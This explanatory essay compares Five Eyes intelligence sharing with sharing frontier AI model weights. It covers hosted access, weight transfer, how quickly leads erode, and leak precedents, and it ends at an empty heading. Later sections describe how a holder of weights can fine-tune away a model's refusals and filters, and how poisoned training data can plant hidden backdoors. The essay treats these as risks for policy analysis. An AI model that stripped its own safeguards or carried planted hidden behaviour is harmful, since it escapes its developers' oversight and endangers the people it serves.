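# How sharing frontier AI model weights differs from sharing intelligence

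## What is being compared when allies share intelligence and when they share an AI model?

Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It began as a wartime arrangement between the first two. In February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the Second World War, American code-breakers travelled to Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. There the British revealed that they could read the German Enigma cipher, and the Americans revealed that they could read the Japanese cipher known as Purple. These were among the two countries' most closely guarded secrets. On 5 March 1946 the two governments signed what is now called the UKUSA Agreement, which is still the basis of the alliance. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* recounts that the US Army and Navy had by then built their own wartime links with Canada,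 Australia and New Zealand. Canada joined the agreement in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956.

A handful of companies, most of them American, make the most capable AI systems, and governments now treat those systems as a matter of national security. People who want the United States to share them with its allies now cite Five Eyes as evidence that close allies can share dangerous things and keep them secure. Sceptics reply that an AI model is too unlike a secret report for the precedent to mean much. Judging between these views requires knowing what the alliance shares, what a model consists of, and what "sharing" a model could mean.

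### Reports, answers and weights

Britain's GCHQ and America's NSA collect signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications. In an anniversary letter, they described their exchange as one of "communication, translation, analysis, and code breaking information" (GCHQ and NSA, 2021). Much of this consists of intelligence products, which are the reports, translations, intercepts and assessments that one service passes to a reader, as distinct from the means of producing them. From a translated telephone call, a minister in Canberra can learn what a foreign general said last Tuesday, but not how the call was intercepted, and the translation does not enable Australia to intercept the next one.

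The members also share some of their means of collecting intelligence. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists collection methods among the things they share. The UKUSA Agreement calls this know-how "methods and techniques". The British and American services work so closely that, as a senior British official told Byman, customers "seldom know which country generated either the access or the product itself".

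A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the system performs well. When a user asks the model a question, the text goes to a data centre, where processors run it through the weights and send back an answer. *Classified frontier* (2026), a blog post on government use of AI, explains that the weights stay on the servers throughout. The user therefore receives only an answer, while whoever holds the weights can produce any number of answers, on any subject, without asking anyone.

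An ally that receives a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi K3 model, recommends running it on at least sixty-four accelerators, the specialised processors that AI systems need. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, cites this guidance to show that having the weights is "necessary but not sufficient".

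The natural counterpart of an intelligence report is an AI model's answer, not its weights, which are closer to a code-breaking technique or a listening station. Whether a precedent exists therefore depends on whether the allies propose to share the model's answers or its weights.

### Five ways to share a model

The mildest form of sharing is to pass on findings. For example, one ally might use its model to search for flaws in the software that runs power stations, then send its partners the list. The owner keeps the weights, and the partners receive an ordinary intelligence product. Five Eyes already shares assessments of AI this way. In June 2026 it issued a joint warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the timeline as months, not years. Findings about the model itself can be more sensitive. *Which Information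 should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examines what AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, might tell one another. It places pre-release test results in the same "high trust" category as the weights, because a leak could benefit the developer's competitors.

With hosted access, the partner's officials use the model over a network, much as the public uses a chatbot, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can log, limit or end their use. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* contrasts this with technology that a country sells and hands over, because a hosted model can remain under the supplier's control after the partner has started to rely on it. Allies saw this control used in June 2026, when a US directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until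 Washington lifted the restrictions, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts. Users can still copy some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them.

Some government work happens on networks with no outside connection, where a hosted model cannot be used. Locked on-site deployment is meant for these networks. The weights are kept in the partner's own data centre, encrypted or sealed, so that the partner has physical possession and can run the model but cannot read or copy the files. Weights cannot be downloaded onto such a network, so they have to be delivered physically, which the United States has already had to do at home. *Classified frontier* reports that in May 2025 a representative of the American developer OpenAI brought the weights of o3, then its leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory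 in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. They were for a supercomputer on a classified network.

In a weight transfer, the partner receives a copy of the model that it can run and alter without the owner, who also keeps the weights. The partner can fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behavior) on its own secret data. This independence appeals to governments worried about losing access. *Sovereign by necessity* advises planners to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, rather than rely on a channel that someone else could close. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, amounts to weight transfer to the whole world. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, says that available weights could bolster cooperation with allies, but that rivals could use the same weights to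 improve their armies and intelligence services.

Finally, partners can develop a model jointly. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, recommends this to mid-sized economies. It expects them otherwise to face a choice between "dependency and weakness" because, by its figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. (Here, "middle powers" means the advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as the UK, Japan, Korea or Canada.) Joint development sits at the far end of the scale because the partners acquire the know-how as well as the model. But who holds the weights depends on what they agree, so a country can pay for part of a model and send scientists to help build it without ever possessing a copy.

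### Who draws the comparison

The idea of extending Five Eyes to technology predates today's AI models. In April 2019, Breaking Defense's *Build a Five Eyes for military tech sharing* reported on a paper that urged the United States and a few allies to rewrite their rules for developing and sharing critical military technology, using the intelligence alliance as their template.

Congress took up the AI version four years later, in November 2023, when Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced the "Five AIs Act". Gallagher said he wanted to keep adversaries, "particularly the Chinese Communist Party", from turning AI into a weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (2023). Senators Rosen and Budd introduced U.S. Congress' *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024) on 9 May 2024.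 Their bill would have given the Secretary of Defense 90 days to set up a working group for an "artificial intelligence initiative among the Five Eyes countries". The group was to compare the systems the five countries use in defence and intelligence, find ways to make them work together, write a shared strategy for research and testing, and jointly identify and source AI systems.

The bill would not have required anyone to hand over weights. Technical data that a country produced in a joint project would have stayed under that country's own export controls, outside the jurisdiction of the other four. So the proposal that used the alliance's name most openly was about coordination between owners of separate systems.

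The bill did not pass, and AGORA's *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* identified a revised version of it in the annual defence bill, and Congress enacted that provision. The final text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087*, creates a very similar working group for the "allies and partners of the United States" and lets the Secretary choose which of them to invite. It no longer mentions the "Five Eyes". The text gives no reason for the change, which makes it weak evidence, but legislators evidently did not consider the five-country group essential to the task.

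In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", in which the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies would pool money, build a giant computing cluster and train frontier models on it. His closest analogy is the F-35 fighter project, which the United States leads and allies buy into at three levels, each with a different degree of access. Allies would share a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would also contribute chips, scientists and electricity.

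Allies might also bring spies. Belfield notes that discussions of this risk keep returning to Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed atomic secrets from the wartime Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Part of Belfield's answer is that the United States already shares military intelligence with its partners in NATO and in AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and Australia, and trusts the other Five Eyes members with even more sensitive material. All these allies have satisfied the United States about their security well enough to sustain "a deep trusted relationship". Belfield argues that if they can protect those secrets, they can be partners in a secure AI project.

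The precedent matters less than it first seems to, because of the safeguards Belfield suggests. The clusters would stand on American soil, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. As long as the weights stay there and allies use the model through hosted access, the scheme depends much less on allied security. The allies' record becomes critical under Belfield's second option, in which the project sends the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. He compares this to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations and, following the nuclear analogy, wants monitoring to catch copying and dangerous fine-tuning. This suggests that even a supporter of the idea would not rely on trust alone when transferring weights. Belfield ranks the allied project against a private project and a purely American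 one, placing it first for safety and legitimacy, second for security and last for feasibility.

The third proposal comes from *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny. They call for "coalition defense", in which the United States and its partners would jointly study what hostile states and other malicious users could do with the most advanced models, and prepare countermeasures. They write that extending this work to Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", since the alliance has its own history in the collection of signals intelligence. They would start from the cooperation between the British and American AI safety institutes and widen it on its merits. They still draw on Five Eyes for "a heritage of how to grow trust across borders" and for precedents in security and counterintelligence cooperation.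 This is a smaller claim than Belfield's and easier to defend, because it concerns the habits of institutions and leaves open what exactly they share.

Zelikow and colleagues also recall that Britain and the United States worked closely on atomic weapons during the war, but that their nuclear relationship then broke down and took years to repair. Belfield adds that Britain and Canada had given research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States afterwards denied them access to the bomb. Yet Washington and London signed the UKUSA Agreement within a year of the war's end. They trusted each other enough to share signals intelligence, but not enough to share the bomb. Anyone who cites Five Eyes in favour of sharing frontier models should therefore explain whether a frontier model is more like signals intelligence or the bomb.

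### Which differences count

The case against the comparison rests on four differences. First, Zelikow and colleagues take it as obvious that bad actors who get hold of weights "will strip away guardrails" and retrain the model for their own purposes, whereas a company that hosts a model could in theory monitor such misuse. Second, they observe that companies, not governments, still control the capabilities. They make this point against analogies with arms control, but it applies equally to analogies with an intelligence alliance, in which government agencies exchange what they collect themselves. Third, critics can add that intelligence goes out of date while weights keep working, so a mistake in sharing weights lasts longer. Fourth, they can add that the Soviet threat held Five Eyes together, while today's allies agree less about what the threat from AI is or whom it comes from.

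Each of these differences is real to some degree, but a difference weakens the comparison only if the feature that differs helped make intelligence sharing work. Any two things differ in many ways, and most of those differences do not undermine an analogy between them.

Byman explains why intelligence sharing has worked among the five countries. They have common values, interests and a language. They divide the labour, so the United States relies on Australia for signals intelligence in Australia's region instead of duplicating the effort. They exchange liaison officers, staff important facilities together and hand tasks from one time zone to the next. They have reportedly agreed not to spy on one another. Decades of cooperation have built personal friendships and institutional trust. That trust has survived serious security lapses in all five countries, and cooperation has nearly always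 resumed after leaks.

A cleared official can read an intelligence report at a desk, while a frontier model is useless without a room full of accelerators. This difference is large but matters little for this comparison, because nothing in Byman's account depends on reports being easy to handle. The allies have built and staffed expensive installations together for decades. A partner's need for a data centre raises the cost of sharing but does not change the grounds for trust.

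Reciprocity is a more serious problem for the comparison. The exchange within Five Eyes has never been equal; a 2017 report that Byman cites put the American share of the intelligence that Australia receives through the alliance at 90 per cent. But Australia could offer something that the United States lacked and wanted, whereas New Zealand has no frontier model to offer in return for an American one. This difference matters because the division of labour helped to make intelligence sharing work.

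This need not rule out sharing a model, since allies can offer other things in return. Belfield points to the machines that make advanced chips, which come from the Netherlands, and to the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. None of those countries belongs to Five Eyes. Britain and Canada can contribute scientists, and Canada has cheap energy, but the countries with the most to offer are mostly outside the alliance whose eighty years of trust serve as the precedent.

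Byman's list may leave out conditions that helped intelligence sharing work. It draws on published studies and more than 35 interviews with officials and experts, who naturally talk about what they built, such as liaison posts, joint facilities and rules. They have less reason to mention conditions they could take for granted. For example, most of the alliance's secrets would have been worth little to a thief a few years later. This may have made them much easier to share, but an official explaining why the alliance lasted is unlikely to mention it. So for each difference, one has to ask whether intelligence sharing would have worked without the feature in question, whether or not it appears on anyone's list.

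## How quickly do intelligence reports and model weights lose their value?

Sceptics of the Five Eyes comparison argue, with a good deal of truth, that intelligence goes out of date while model weights keep working. On this view, the damage from a leaked report fades over time, but the damage from leaked weights is permanent. However, intelligence services also hold secrets that last for decades, and part of a model's value disappears within months.

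### What goes stale in intelligence

Military staffs plan for information to lose its value. A commander's request for information can include a "latest time information is of value", after which even an accurate answer can no longer affect the decision. The deadline has to leave time to process the information, send it and act on it.

A report of a convoy's position loses its value about as quickly as any intelligence can. Suppose a decrypted message gives the exact position of a convoy moving at ten knots, but not its course. After one hour, the convoy could be anywhere within ten nautical miles of that point, so searchers would have to cover about 314 square nautical miles. After 24 hours, the radius is 240 nautical miles and the search area is about 181,000 square nautical miles, 576 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the elapsed time.

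Strategic assessments last much longer. An estimate of how many submarines a country can build in a year holds until that country gains or loses a shipyard. Even raw messages can stay useful for years if they bear on an open question. In the Venona project, American and British code-breakers worked until 1980 on Soviet messages from the 1940s. In 1949, messages sent five years earlier helped them identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

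A broken cipher yields new reports every day for as long as the other side keeps using it. Its value can hold steady until the other side changes the cipher, then fall to almost nothing overnight. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December.

The UKUSA partners wrote rules for delivering reports quickly and for protecting sources, which stay useful much longer. An appendix to their agreement required each side to send the other its communications intelligence "continuously, currently and without request", and to use radio unless a slower route would obviously do. The *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), dated a week before the agreement, state that the time limit for safeguarding this information "never expires".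 Even officials who read the secret in a newspaper had to keep silent until the government explicitly notified them that the obligation was over.

The rules were meant to protect the source. Commanders were generally not to risk it for a momentary tactical advantage. Before attacking a target revealed by a decrypt, forces were to send out reconnaissance or stage some other deception wherever practicable, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. A convoy's position might be useful for only a few hours, but sinking the convoy with no reconnaissance aircraft in sight could reveal to the enemy that its cipher had been broken. The grades of secrecy also protected the source. An intercepted message that nobody had yet worked on was "confidential", while the text produced by breaking its cipher was "top secret", regardless of its content or age.

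The secrets did eventually come out. Britain allowed the first insider's account of the Enigma decrypts to be published in 1974, and the NSA released the 1946 regulations in 2010, with some passages still blacked out. But a secrecy rule without an expiry date shows that the two governments were willing to entrust each other with knowledge they expected to protect indefinitely, so it is hard to argue that the allies could share only because their secrets would soon be worthless. The rule does not prove that every secret stayed valuable, since officials also keep secrets out of caution.

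Leaked model weights keep working for both the owner and the thief, whereas a leaked intelligence source can become useless to everyone. For example, once the other side learns that its cipher has been broken, it changes the cipher and the break stops working.

### Ability lasts, but a lead does not

A file of weights performs the same calculation whenever someone runs it. A model that can write a certain program in 2026 will still be able to write it in 2036, if its holder has a machine that can run it. Britain's AI Security Institute describes this permanence as both a benefit and a danger of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw, but if the model has dangerous abilities, the risk of misuse is "persistent and irreversible".

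An old model ages in some ways, because its training data doesn't cover later events and the kinds of software it learned to write become outdated. But it may become easier to run as hardware improves. Ferrari (July 2026) pointed out in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the file alone takes up 1.4 terabytes. That is far more than a laptop can handle today, but a company's servers could run it.

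A frontier model is valuable partly for its abilities and partly for the lead it gives over people who have nothing as good. That lead shrinks as they catch up, and open-weight models offer a convenient way to measure how fast. Once anyone can download an equally good model, a stolen or shared copy gives its holder no advantage over others. Rival companies with closed models may catch up sooner, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is closer to an upper limit on how long the lead lasts than to an average.

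### How long the lead lasts

The newest measurement, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 130 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

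These are the lags on release day, when they are shortest. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better. The average gap was four months. Because the models' scores combine many benchmarks and carry some uncertainty, the researchers recalculated them many times on random resamples of the results. They counted the open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations, which is a generous test. When they required the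 open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that the makers of open-weight models tune them harder to the public tests. If so, the longer lag better indicates how the models would perform on tasks they weren't tuned for, which include most of what an intelligence service would want.

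The lag also differs from skill to skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall it performed about as well as an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, but at hacking it matched one from February, a lag of about four. AISI also found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks, but nearly seven on long simulated attacks. A rank on a general index can hide a wide gap in one skill. Ferrari reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world in mid-July. Yet when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models averaged 20.

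All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use, as Raschka and Epoch AI's researchers both acknowledge. The published lags therefore probably understate the gap to the best existing model.

This helps to explain why *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which makes the case for joint development by the middle powers, gives two figures for how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A table of the options open to these countries puts the gap at "more than 6 months". Two pages later, the paper says that some open models nearly match the frontier "in certain capabilities, with only a 3-month lag". Three months was also the average that Epoch AI had published a few weeks earlier. Both figures are defensible, but for different purposes. A government can use the shorter one to estimate when a free model will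 be good enough for office work, but it should use the longer one to estimate how long a leaked model would leave a thief ahead on difficult and unfamiliar tasks.

Abecassis and colleagues also expected the lag to grow, because security agencies would press developers not to release the weights of dangerous models. That remains possible, but a year later there is little sign of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated a ban and declined to impose one. Measurements differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

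### A copy taken today

Suppose a closed model comes out on 5 December 2026 and a thief copies its weights the same day. If open-weight models catch up as fast as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the thief's lead over people who use free models ends on 7 February 2027. With Epoch AI's average lag, it ends in early April, or in early June on the stricter test. Judging by the secret benchmarks, it ends between August and October. An ally that receives the weights legitimately would lose its lead on the same dates.

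The lag is counted from a model's release, so the lead gained by copying a model is the lag minus the model's age. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, so someone who copied the Claude model 60 days after its release would have been ahead for four days. Copying a model before its release gives a lead longer than the full lag, which makes unreleased models the better target for a thief.

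Mozilla's figures show both how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. They are based on data from METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model of February 2026, scored about 12 hours. This task length doubles every 5.5 months among closed models, and Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. When a 12-hour model comes out, the best open-weight model can therefore manage tasks of 12 ÷ 2^(4.4/5.5) hours, or about 6.9 hours. The table follows a copy of such a model, assuming that open-weight models stay 4.4 months behind and the pace does not change.

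| Months after release | Task length, copied model | Task length, best open-weight model | Copy relative to open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 1.74 |
| 4.4 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1.00 |
| 12 | 12 hours | 31 hours | 0.38 |
| 24 | 12 hours | 142 hours | 0.08 |

For about the first four months, the holder of a copy of the weights can use it for seven- to twelve-hour jobs that free models usually fail at. The developer's customers can do the same, but under the developer's supervision. After those four months, the copy still does these jobs as well as before, but a free model can do them too, and after a year nobody with a choice would use the copy. Free models could easily catch up sooner. In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that open-weight models can do doubles every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would match the copy in about three months.

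A model's loss of value does not undo what its holder has already achieved with it. If a thief used the model in January to steal the designs of a weapon, the thief would still have those designs in April.

A leak of model weights mostly gives the thief early access to abilities that free models would have provided later. If a model with dangerous abilities leaks in December and free models match it the following June, the thief gains six months. Six months can matter a great deal, but it is a much smaller harm than the permanent loss that sceptics describe. This holds only if companies keep releasing weights close to the frontier, and today the strongest of those releases come from a few Chinese companies. If they stopped, the sceptics would be right, because a stolen copy could stay ahead of every freely available model for years.

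### When defenders repair the flaws

A model's value for hacking also depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws it can find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

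The head start from Mythos Preview lasted less than five months. AISI had warned in July that its earlier measurements could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April, 143 days before those two weeks ended. Fasano and colleagues treat the two models as similarly capable. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but they cite a separate assessment in which CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a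 somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3.

If defenders had repaired everything that Mythos Preview could find in those 143 days, a thief with a copy of the weights would have had much less to attack. The weights would have lost value even though the model was as capable as before and no other model had caught up. This resembles a change of cipher, in which the target changes but the tool does not.

Once a flaw is found, it must still be repaired, and the repair protects users only after they install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Using GLM-5.3, the researchers built working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox before the fixes reached users, spending about $1,000 on computing for each.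 The attacks took less than two days to build, so even if every fix reached users within a week, attackers could have as many as five days to use them. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000, so the result does not hold for all software.

A hacking model loses value as defenders fix the backlog of old flaws, but it retains some because programmers keep writing code with new flaws. A stolen copy from April could still do damage next year wherever updates are slow. Among allies, this favours the countries that maintain their systems well.

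Sharing a model for defence is most useful before attackers can download a similar one. A government that received Mythos Preview in April would have had 143 days to search its ministries and power stations for flaws before attackers could download GLM-5.3, a similar model. If it had received Mythos Preview on 14 August, it would have had two weeks. By September, receiving it would have been worth little because the government could have downloaded GLM-5.3 itself.

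## What does a partner gain from a copy?

While a frontier model keeps its lead, a copy of its weights gives an ally something that no report could. Reports are easier to copy than weights, so ease of copying does not explain the difference. Anyone can photograph or remember a page, whereas the weights of Kimi K3 fill 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *27th July 2026* (2026). They would fit on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection could transfer them in about 21 minutes. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), an American research institute, says their large size helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

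### A fact and an ability

A partner with a copy of a model's weights can ask the model new questions without the provider seeing or refusing them. Shared intelligence doesn't allow this. Suppose Britain tells Canada that a new missile can fly 900 kilometres. If Canada later wants to know how the missile finds its target, it has to ask again, and Britain can refuse.

Model weights help a partner work through material it already has, so they are most useful to a service with more intercepts than its staff can read. A partner can't use a model to learn what a foreign general said last Tuesday unless someone intercepted the call and gave the model the recording. A small service that collects little might therefore gain more from an ally's reports than from the weights.

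A service could work through a large amount of material. A user who installed Kimi K3 on two servers posted measurements on Moonshot AI's download page. With 54 requests running at once, the model produced about 147 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about 9.5 million words a day at four tokens to three words. Some of this is reasoning the model writes before it answers, but even if only a quarter were usable text, the two servers would produce as much in a day as 950 translators writing 2,500 words each. Adding servers raises the output roughly in proportion, and the holder can add them without anyone's permission.

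### Unobserved use, fine-tuning and distillation

Holding the weights also gives the partner privacy. With hosted access, the provider keeps records of what the partner asks, and other people can sometimes obtain them. Ferrari recounts that in January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. An intelligence service's questions reveal what it is worried about, so an ally has good reason to keep them off a foreign company's servers.

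The owner loses oversight for the same reason. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT, which it could do because the model ran on its own systems. NTIA notes that when someone runs weights locally, the developer can't tell when or how they are using them. An American company that gave weights to an allied service would have only the service's word that it was not using them against, for example, another ally.

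The holder can also fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards. Developers of a hosted model usually train it to refuse certain requests and run filters on their servers that check its inputs and outputs. A holder of the weights can run the model without the filters and train it on examples of complying with such requests until it stops refusing. Users of a hosted model sometimes get past its refusals with cleverly worded requests, but only temporarily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, contrasts this with possession of the weights, which allows someone to make "a fully unconstrained copy".

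An ally might have a legitimate reason to remove a model's safeguards. For example, analysts who study chemical weapons need a model that will discuss them. But the altered copy would be more dangerous than the original if stolen, because the thief would not have to remove the safeguards.

A partner can fine-tune the model it receives, but this doesn't let it check the model for hidden behaviour. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how an attacker can plant such behaviour through the training data without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. It cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to do this in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A partner can compare a suspicious intelligence report with its other sources, but it could read every number in a file of weights without finding the planted behaviour. A weight transfer therefore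 requires the partner to trust the supplier as well.

Distillation lets the holder pass on part of the model's ability without sharing the weights. Outsiders already do this through hosted access. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the three American agencies accused six companies based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A hosting company can look for such campaigns in its traffic and close the accounts behind them, but if a partner holds the weights, it can generate as many answers as its machines allow, and the owner has no traffic to inspect.

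It would also be hard to prove where the new model came from. Its weights differ from the original's, so comparing the two files would not show that one model learned from the other. Similar answers are weak evidence because many models learn from text that other models wrote. Ferrari says that nobody tracks which models learned from which others. The public knows that Inkling, an American open-weight model, learned partly from a Chinese one because its developer, Thinking Machines, disclosed it. An agreement could require an ally to delete its copy of the weights on a certain date, but any models the ally had trained on the copy's answers would still work.

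### What the file leaves out

A partner needs hardware before it can do any of this, and how much depends first on the size of the file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download. At four bits per weight it would be 1.4 terabytes, but the file is larger partly because four-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, puts a model with one trillion weights at 562.5 gigabytes in a similar format, or 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate Kimi K3 would need 1.575 terabytes, close to its actual size.

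The user who posted the measurements ran the model on 16 Nvidia H200 accelerators, in two servers of eight. Each H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the 1,560 gigabytes of weights need at least 12, and each conversation takes up further memory. NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on eight of its newer GB300 accelerators. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends are for efficiency and are not a minimum. Any Five Eyes government could afford 16 H200s. Serving a whole ministry, with requests from 500 officials running at once, would take about ten times as many, or some 160, although better tuning could reduce that. The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, which may be larger.

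Software and staff are harder to buy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 publicly with instructions, but the user still had trouble running it. One of the two standard programs for running such models used so much memory on the H200s that the model was unusable, and the other worked only after two fixes to the official recipe. A closed model is likely to depend on software that its developer has never released. An ally that received only the weights would have to write a replacement for that software, so it would probably want some of the developer's engineers too.

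The weights also leave out most of the knowledge of how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that this know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people. Engineers can convey some of it in a short conversation, so an ally might learn more from the engineers who come to install the weights than from the weights themselves.

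The partner also doesn't receive updates unless the owner chooses to send them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A copy spares the partner such an expense only once. The partner has to ask again when the next model comes out, and within months its copy may be no better than a free model.

### Two leaks from the American side

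Two leaks of American secrets show how losing reports differs from losing tools. In early 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared photographs of secret documents with a small group on Discord, a chat service. The press noticed in April, and the FBI arrested him on the 13th. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

One of the documents, from late February 2023, projected that Ukraine would run out of missiles for its S-300 air-defence systems by early May. That was valuable to Russia in April but much less useful by the summer, when the projected date had passed. Other documents showed how deeply American intelligence had penetrated Russian ministries. That harm could last longer, since Russia could look for the sources and cut them off. There is no public estimate of the financial damage.

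The other leak began in August 2016, when a group called the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. According to RAND, WannaCry hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and estimates of its cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. British hospitals and surgeries cancelled around 19,000 appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It destroyed data and, by the estimate RAND cites, cost more than $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

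The leaked tools caused only part of this. NotPetya entered its first victims through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and also spread using stolen passwords. But the leak let other states use American tools against targets the NSA would never have chosen, including the hospitals of its closest ally. The NSA could not recall the tools or control who used them. A leak of weights would be similar in these respects.

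The two kinds of leak differ in how defenders can respond. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch for it on 14 March 2017, a month before the tool became public. WannaCry spread because so many organisations had not installed the patch. The harm continued into August 2018, 16 months after the leak, when a variant of WannaCry stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. RAND gives a more extreme example of lasting harm, the ransomware SamSam, which broke into computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012.

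No software company can release an update that disables a stolen model. A model that is good at hacking can look for another flaw when someone repairs the first, and it can also do tasks unrelated to hacking. Losing hacking tools like EternalBlue was worse in one way, because a criminal could run EternalBlue on a laptop, while a frontier model needs servers. That requirement would slow down a gang more than a government.

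### How each holder adds to the risk

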